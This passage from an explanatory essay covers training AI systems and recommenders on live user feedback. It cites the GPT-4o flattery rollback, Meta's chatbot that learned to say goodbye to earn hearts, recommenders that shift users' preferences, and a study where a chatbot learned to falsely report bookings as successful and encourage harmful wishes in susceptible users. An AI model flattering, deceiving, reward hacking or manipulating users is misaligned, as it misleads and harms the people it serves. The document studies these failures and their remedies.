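which means u > 0.375. Two changes that each shift 0.2 of the weight toward pleasing the user would pass separate tests, because the honest answer still wins at 0.2. Together they bring the weight to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins.

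OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days affected a great many conversations.

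OpenAI had research on related problems, but its release process had no direct test for sycophancy. A larger A/B test of the same kind would not have helped much, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the answers. To test for sycophancy directly, a tester could, for example, describe a family quarrel once from the sister's side and once from the brother's, and count how often the model tells both that they are right. Such a test needs no users and could run on every version.

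OpenAI has since said it will:

- include sycophancy tests in its release process;
- treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as its personality or reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results look good;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release;
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback;
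- announce small updates too, and explain their known limitations.

The second change addresses the mistake most directly, because the testers had noticed something and OpenAI overruled them. Volunteers may help less, since people who sign up to try a new chatbot could enjoy flattery as much as anyone else.

### More hearts, more goodbyes

Meta ran into a similar problem in a controlled experiment that makes the cause clearer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users give to only about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, though this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back.

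They trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Training then combined this model's score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, users talked to one of three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts. The helpfulness figures come from a separate reward model based on expert ratings.

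| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when a conversation ends on a friendly note, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight said goodbye in reply after reply while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

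At a rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase in hearts is about 3 more per 10,000 messages, while replies with "bye" rose by about 208 per 10,000.

The reward model had seemed trustworthy because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so their training hadn't specifically rewarded exploiting the score. When the researchers did train for hearts, the score still correctly predicted an increase, but a rule that approved any version with a higher score would have approved the one that kept saying goodbye.

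Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies from the three versions, while the live measure was still improving. They warn that this doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes. For now, they limit the hacking by trying several weights and choosing a moderate one. They also suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that score well on helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

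### When the harmed people don't supply the reward

*OneRec-V2* claims that training on direct user feedback avoids reward hacking because there is no reward model to make wrong predictions. This removes one source of error, but someone still has to decide which reactions to reward. OneRec compares how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched other videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter earn a reward of 1, videos the user explicitly disliked earn −1, and all others earn 0. A learner can raise this reward by recommending videos that people find hard to turn off but later regret watching.

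The choice of reward also affected what improved. In the main app, training on this feedback raised time spent by 0.30% and comments by 0.9%. Training with a reward model that combined several goals raised time spent by 0.27% and comments by 15.5%. These results don't show which version people would prefer after a month.

Kuaishou ran its main test of the finished system for a week on 5% of traffic, and the new model handled only part of that group's requests. In a separate group of 1%, it handled all requests. Likes rose by 15% and comments by 29% in the main app, but views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 45% there and by 37% in Kuaishou's lighter app.

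This loss falls mainly on people who make new videos, but the reward comes from viewers, who can't press "dislike" on a video they never see. Views of new videos would therefore need their own guardrail metric. The 1% group also shows why a team should test a policy at full strength on a few users, since a harm can look small when the policy makes only some of the decisions for each user.

Advertising has a similar division between those who benefit and those who see the result. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AdLlama to write ads that attract clicks. They built its reward from past cases where an advertiser tried several texts with the same picture and audience. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, about 3.3% of views led to clicks, compared with 3.1% for a model trained only to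 imitate good examples, a relative increase of 6.7%. Their standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for that increase.

AdLlama learned from old records in a single round, so Jiang and colleagues don't call it online learning. An advertiser also had to select each text before users saw it, which gave the advertiser time to reject misleading lines, although advertisers want clicks too. The trial measured clicks, not whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

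*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu et al., 2026) describes another advertising system, which learns continuously through frequent online updates. It serves over 400 million Kuaishou users and raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2% in live tests. Revenue is a clear measure for the company, but it is little evidence of whether the advertisements were good for users.

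### What speed gives and what it costs

Fast feedback makes some faults easy to find. A sudden fall in the share of Composer's responses that contain edits shows up on a chart, and the team can compare the versions before and after the fall. Once the team corrects the reward, the next version can reach users about five hours later. A company that releases a model every two months can restore an old version just as quickly, but may have to wait much longer for a trained replacement.

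The GPT-4o case shows the limits of this advantage. OpenAI did not recognise the problem until the third day after the release began, although its prompt change took effect that same night. If OpenAI had released a new version every five hours, 19 versions would have gone out between the start of that release and the start of the rollback. Later versions would have trained on reactions to the flattering answers of earlier ones. The team would then need to identify the last good version and remove the newer data, or the next round of training could bring the flattery back.

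A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for people to try each version. OpenAI's expert testers spend significant time with a model before launch, and their impressions were the best warning it had. Nobody can do this for all 34 versions released in a week. People can review a version once a day, or whenever a measure of behaviour changes, but most versions will reach users after only automatic tests.

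Automatic tests can miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the one before. Suppose every version is 0.2% worse on some measure, which is too little to detect. After a week, the loss is

1 − 0.998³⁴ ≈ 6.6%

even though every version passed. Comparing each new version with a fixed one from last month as well would catch this. Strict thresholds have a cost too. If the tests wrongly reject 5% of good versions, they will raise one or two false alarms a week, and staff may start to ignore them.

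Live comparisons become harder for the same reason. If the news app gave each new version to 10% of its users and sent messages evenly around the clock, about 208,000 people in that group would receive a message in five hours. Detecting a typical rise in opens takes 760,000 people per group, so the next version would arrive long before the test of the current one was finished. Keeping one group on a fixed version would show whether the loop as a whole helps, but not which version caused any harm.

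Gains measured against a changing baseline also can't simply be added up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point about YouTube's recommender, where each improvement became the baseline for the next test. If 34 versions each appear 0.1% better than the last, the total gain may not be 3.4%, because some of those differences are chance and others may shrink when the changes are combined.

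Slower experiments can detect effects that a five-hour comparison would miss. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20% of Kuaishou users from November to December 2024 that found a 0.021% rise in weekly retention. Kuaishou is so large that it considers even this small change important, but it needs stable groups and several weeks to measure it. Changes in users themselves can take even longer to measure.

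A team can also collect fresh data but update the policy from them only at intervals. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *TAGR* that continuous online reinforcement learning can destabilise a model by repeatedly disturbing what it learned from past behaviour. Their system recommends advertisements for live shopping broadcasts, where products and prices can change within minutes. It trains on fresh choices from the current policy only at intervals, and in between it trains on records of what users did, to preserve its earlier behaviour. In the company's own test, the whole system raised revenue by 16.1% over the previous one, but it included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much updating at intervals contributed.

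For part of its training of Copilot's edit suggestions, GitHub uses reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, rather than live user reactions, to judge their quality. The model can learn from a bad suggestion without any programmer seeing it, and the team can check the grader before training starts. The grader's scores can still differ from what programmers want, so the finished model needs a test with real users.

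For the news app, a fast loop would suit choosing what hour to send a message, if the hour stays within the daytime limits and readers' reactions arrive the same day. Headline wording needs more care, because readers open a message before they can discover that its headline is misleading. The team could let the loop choose among headlines that an editor has approved, and train on new wording only after someone has read it.

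## Harms that appear after the test has ended

A reader usually realizes that a headline was misleading soon after she opens the article, but she is much less likely to notice that a year of crime alerts has changed what she wants to read. If she likes her new reading, she won't complain, and her clicks will count as success.

### Serving the reader or changing her

A learner that counts future rewards can increase them either by sending readers what they want or by changing readers so that they open more of what it sends. The return is a sum of opens, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

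Suppose the news app's readers are either calm or anxious, and each day the app can send a general story or an alarming crime story. A calm reader opens 30% of general stories and 20% of crime stories. An anxious reader opens 10% of general stories and 60% of crime stories. Each crime story, opened or not, has a 10% chance of making a calm reader anxious, and anxious readers stay anxious.

A bandit would send a calm reader general stories because she opens more of them, but a learner that plans ahead would start with crime stories. A crime story gets 0.1 fewer opens today but has a 10% chance of adding 0.3 opens to every later day. That is an average gain of 0.03 opens a day, which makes up for the initial loss after four days. If later opens are discounted, the crime story is still worth sending whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.77.

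If the app sends a calm reader only crime stories, she is still calm on day t with probability 0.9^(t−1). Her expected opens over 30 days are

Σ_{t=1..30} [0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9^(t−1)] ≈ 14.2

If she were shown general stories, she would open 9. Suppose that before the month began, she would have valued each general story she opened at +1 and each crime story at −1, because she regrets reading crime stories.

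| | Only general stories | Only crime stories |
|---|---|---|
| Opens in the first 7 days | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Opens in 30 days | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| Value of the 30 days by her first judgement | +9.0 | −14.2 |
| Chance that she is anxious after 30 days | 0% | 96% |

A test that compared weekly totals would show no difference, although about half the readers shown crime stories would already be anxious. Their daily opens would have risen from 0.20 to 0.39 during the week, which the team would probably take as a good sign. A satisfaction survey at the end of the month might not help either, because an anxious reader may say she values crime stories.

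### Learners that changed simulated users

Nearly all the research on this incentive uses simulated users, partly because deliberately training a system to manipulate real people would be unethical. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner acts on the incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change an algorithm causes in its own future data, for example by making users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones.

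Researchers built a small game in which cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the next round. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to change a user in a way that increases later reward. A learner with γ = 0 optimizes only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate, and simple learners with this setting almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, even though the reward and γ were unchanged, because learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds scored higher and were copied.

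Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users always became more interested in a topic after seeing an article about it. With the outer loop, the recommender learned faster to predict clicks, and users' interests changed sooner and further. The researchers had built the change in interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can speed it up.

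Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a far-sighted learner 30 recommendations per user and three sources to choose from: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. One of the five simulated users clicked 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The learner spent roughly the first quarter of the recommendations finding out a user's politics. It mostly sent articles from the opposing side in the second quarter, which users seldom clicked, then articles from their own side in the second half. It didn't do this to the centrist user, whom its recommendations couldn't polarise.

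A much cruder policy earned about as much by recommending at random for the first third and then sticking with the source that had done best. Yet the learner learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. A company could therefore rule out such a strategy and lose little, but it can't count on training to avoid it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, scored recommenders by more than one version of a user's preferences. In their simulation, u_t stands for the user's current preferences and x_t for the item she chooses, both as lists of numbers, and her engagement is the product x_t·u_t. They scored the same choices again by her initial preferences u₀, and by the preferences u_t^rnd that she would have developed with random recommendations. Their penalised learner maximises a weighted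 sum of all three:

E[ Σ_t ( x_t·u_t + ν₁ x_t·u₀ + ν₂ x_t·u_t^rnd ) ]

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement but scored worst on what users had originally wanted. The penalised one did well on the last two scores because they were part of its reward. Its engagement was about 30% lower, at 5.28 compared with 7.49. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower, but a company that depends on advertising would consider it a large drop.

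A real platform doesn't know its users' preferences, so the researchers also estimated them from logs of simulated choices. The penalised policy scored higher than the unpenalised one under the estimated preferences, as it did under the true ones. But the far-sighted policy's estimated score by initial preferences was 1.28, while its true score was −0.08, so a team relying on the estimates would have underestimated the harm. The researchers also chose a setting in which a policy benefits from changing users, and they note that this isn't true of every real setting.

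### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

A chatbot can gain from manipulation without planning weeks ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of only one or two turns. After each round of ratings, they updated the model and collected new conversations, much as a company could do with its customers.

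In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the model as if to a therapist and rated it highly when it encouraged harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Although the model had already had safety training, it learned to encourage such wishes within a few rounds.

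The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't state that these users were gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored no worse than before training.

Two obvious remedies did poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. It stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

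Reading real conversations can reveal harms that a standard test misses. If a chatbot misleads every susceptible user and 2% of conversations are with such users, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one case. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is under 10%. The reviewer also has to recognise the manipulation, which is harder when the chatbot remarks on the weather than when it praises drug use.

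Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, whose preferences came from a language model. They cite a study by other researchers in which models trained on human feedback misled real people in lower-stakes tasks. No one knows how many real users would reward harmful advice. The 2% result matters because a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn to give it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this effect of ratings to the comparisons people make between answers. If people tend to prefer answers that accept a question's premise, the reward model learns to favor agreement, and training makes the chatbot agree more, even when the premise is false. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update fits this account. *Position* (2026) describes reports of people whose delusions deepened while a chatbot kept affirming them. Such reports can't establish how often this happens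 or whether the chatbot caused it, but a test lasting a few days would probably miss it.

Researchers have also begun to build changing preferences into users simulated by language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films, and after more than about 20 pages they tended to rate films in those genres higher. People show a similar effect, but according to the paper, the simulated effect needs more validation. A language model may also give higher ratings only because it infers from the viewing record that its character likes horror.

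### Feed experiments on real people

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) contrasts simulations, which rest on assumptions about users, with live experiments, which observe real users only briefly. The best recent evidence on political views comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample had 4,965 people, about 46% of them Democrats and 21% Republicans, according to PsyPost (2026). Bocconi University reports that the researchers worked independently of X and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed.

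Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed on X increased users' engagement and moved their opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a blog post about the study.

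Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no effect on political attitudes, the University of St.Gallen reports. This is likely because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, including those of conservative activists, and the chronological feed still showed them posts from those accounts. Switching to the algorithmic feed did change people's opinions on issues, but Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on partisanship.

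Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effects. One possible explanation, based on the X result, is that removing an algorithm may not undo what it has already done. But the X result doesn't prove that Meta's algorithms had an effect, because the platforms differ.

The seven-week experiment on X detected a change in opinions, but it was too short to show whether opinions keep moving, level off or drift back over years of use. It also doesn't show that the algorithm learned to change opinions to gain clicks, because a feed that ranks posts by expected engagement could have the same effect without any planning.

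A recommender can also keep changing after a test ends because it has learned from the test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. In the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% compared with a randomly chosen control group. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended, and the researchers tracked it for two months.

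Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. The campaign revealed that these users liked them, and the recommender kept sending more. A one-week test would have detected the increase but missed how long it lasted. The random assignment makes the increase itself convincing, but the explanation is less certain because it relies on patterns in what users saw and watched afterwards.

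Long-term planning has been live on a large platform for years. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a test on YouTube's home page, a recommender that took future engagement into account produced significantly more engagement than a short-sighted one. Engagement would rise whether the system served its users better or changed them, so this result doesn't show which happened.

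### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users the team keeps on a fixed policy for months or years while everyone else gets the new versions. If the news app holds out 1% of its readers for a year, the team can reliably detect a difference between daily unsubscribe rates of 0.100% and about 0.102%. In a one-week test of the same size, the team can reliably detect a rise from 0.100% only if the rate reaches at least about 0.111%.

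The null result on X shows why the timing of a holdout matters. If the team forms the holdout group by switching off a feature that readers have used for years, those readers may still show its effects. Randomly assigning new readers on the day they join gives a cleaner comparison. People in the holdout group miss improvements, so the team should at least give them safety fixes. Even with a holdout group, the team can't tell which of the year's versions drove readers away.

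At the end of a test, the team can also give both groups the same policy and see whether they still behave differently. In the example with crime stories, suppose everyone gets general stories from day 31. Readers who had general stories all along open 30% of them, while those who had crime stories open about 11%, a difference that the weekly totals hid. The campaign on the short-video platform suggests sending both groups identical messages for a while. Otherwise a personalised recommender will keep treating the groups differently because of what it learned during the test, and the team can't tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from changed readers or changed recommendations.

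### Surrogate metrics and surveys

Few teams want to wait a year, so they use a surrogate metric, an early measure that is supposed to predict a later outcome. Suppose that in past tests, each extra open per month went with 0.2 points fewer readers leaving within the year. The crime policy adds 5.2 opens, so the team predicts about 1 point fewer departures. In general, though, the long-run effect is

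Δ_long = β · Δ_early + δ

where β is the past relationship (here −0.2) and δ is any effect that doesn't pass through the early measure. If anxiety drives away another 3% of readers, δ is +3 points and departures rise by about 2 points. The surrogate fails because crime stories raise opens by a different route from the changes in the past tests.

The worse policy can even score higher on the early measure. This can happen with clicks per visit when a policy affects how often people return. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a car maker's website, where offering a discount immediately gets more clicks per visit, but presenting finance and service offers first gets more clicks in total. Thumbtack's same-day reward for notifications may have been a real case of this.

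A team can check a surrogate against several past tests that ran long enough to measure the real outcome. The team has to repeat the check when a new policy works differently from the old ones. Repeating it is especially important when the team starts training on the surrogate, as Meta's experience with training a chatbot to earn hearts showed.

Clicks also don't show what readers think of their own habits, but a survey of considered preference, which asks people what they would want on reflection, can. The news app could ask a random sample in January how much crime news they want to be reading in June, then ask them in June whether they are happy with what they read. It would also need to survey the comparison group, since a real crime wave could change the answers in both groups.

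Surveys miss the people who have left. Suppose 800 of 1,000 readers are satisfied and a new policy drives away 100 of the other 200. Satisfaction among those who remain rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody is happier. The team should also survey people who unsubscribed and report how many didn't answer. Survey answers are safer as a check than as a reward, because a learner trained on them can increase its reward by influencing the answers.

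### Shorter planning horizons

Another approach is to stop the learner from planning far enough ahead to benefit from changing people. In the example with crime stories, any γ below about 0.77 removes the incentive. But a short-sighted learner can still change people by accident. The one in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues did so, though to a lesser degree. In the chatbot experiments, one or two turns were enough for harmful behaviour, because the flattered user gave her rating immediately.

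A team that trains several short-sighted policies and keeps the one with the most opens over a month is manually doing something similar to the outer loop studied by Krueger and colleagues. If one policy happens to favour crime stories, the team will keep it, even though they trained none of the policies to increase opens over a month.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner changed its users, the next learner would get the benefit. This worked in the small game but not in the simulated news recommender.

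A short horizon also removes the learner's incentive to prevent unsubscribes. One compromise is to penalize future unsubscribes without rewarding future opens. This helps with the crime stories unless anxious readers are also less likely to unsubscribe, in which case the learner is again rewarded for making them anxious.

### Teachers change people too

One objection is that education, friendship and good journalism also change what people want. If the app in the example sent science stories instead of crime stories, readers would rarely open them at first, but some would become interested rather than anxious, and opens would rise. The arithmetic would be the same, but few people would call that manipulation.

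Krueger and colleagues reply that giving a learner no incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They usually prefer the first, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A short-sighted recommender can still send a science story that wins a reader over, but it gets no extra reward for her later clicks.

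Carroll and colleagues define some preference changes as safe, such as those that would happen with random recommendations, and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. They accept that this will penalise some harmless policies, and they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. The comparison is the weak point, because a random feed also influences people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits user tampering if it would have recommended something else in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulator but not with real people. The definition would also apply to a recommender that gradually introduced readers to science. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that telling natural changes from tampering requires a better understanding of how preferences develop.

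A change in preferences isn't a harm in itself, and a reader's first judgement can't be the only standard, since someone who said in January that science bored her may be glad in June that she was wrong. But the team can't use clicks to distinguish her from a reader the app has made anxious, so it has to tell both readers what the app did and ask what they think of the change. The first probably wouldn't mind learning that the app had sent her stories she might come to like, but the second would learn that it had made her anxious because anxious people open more messages.
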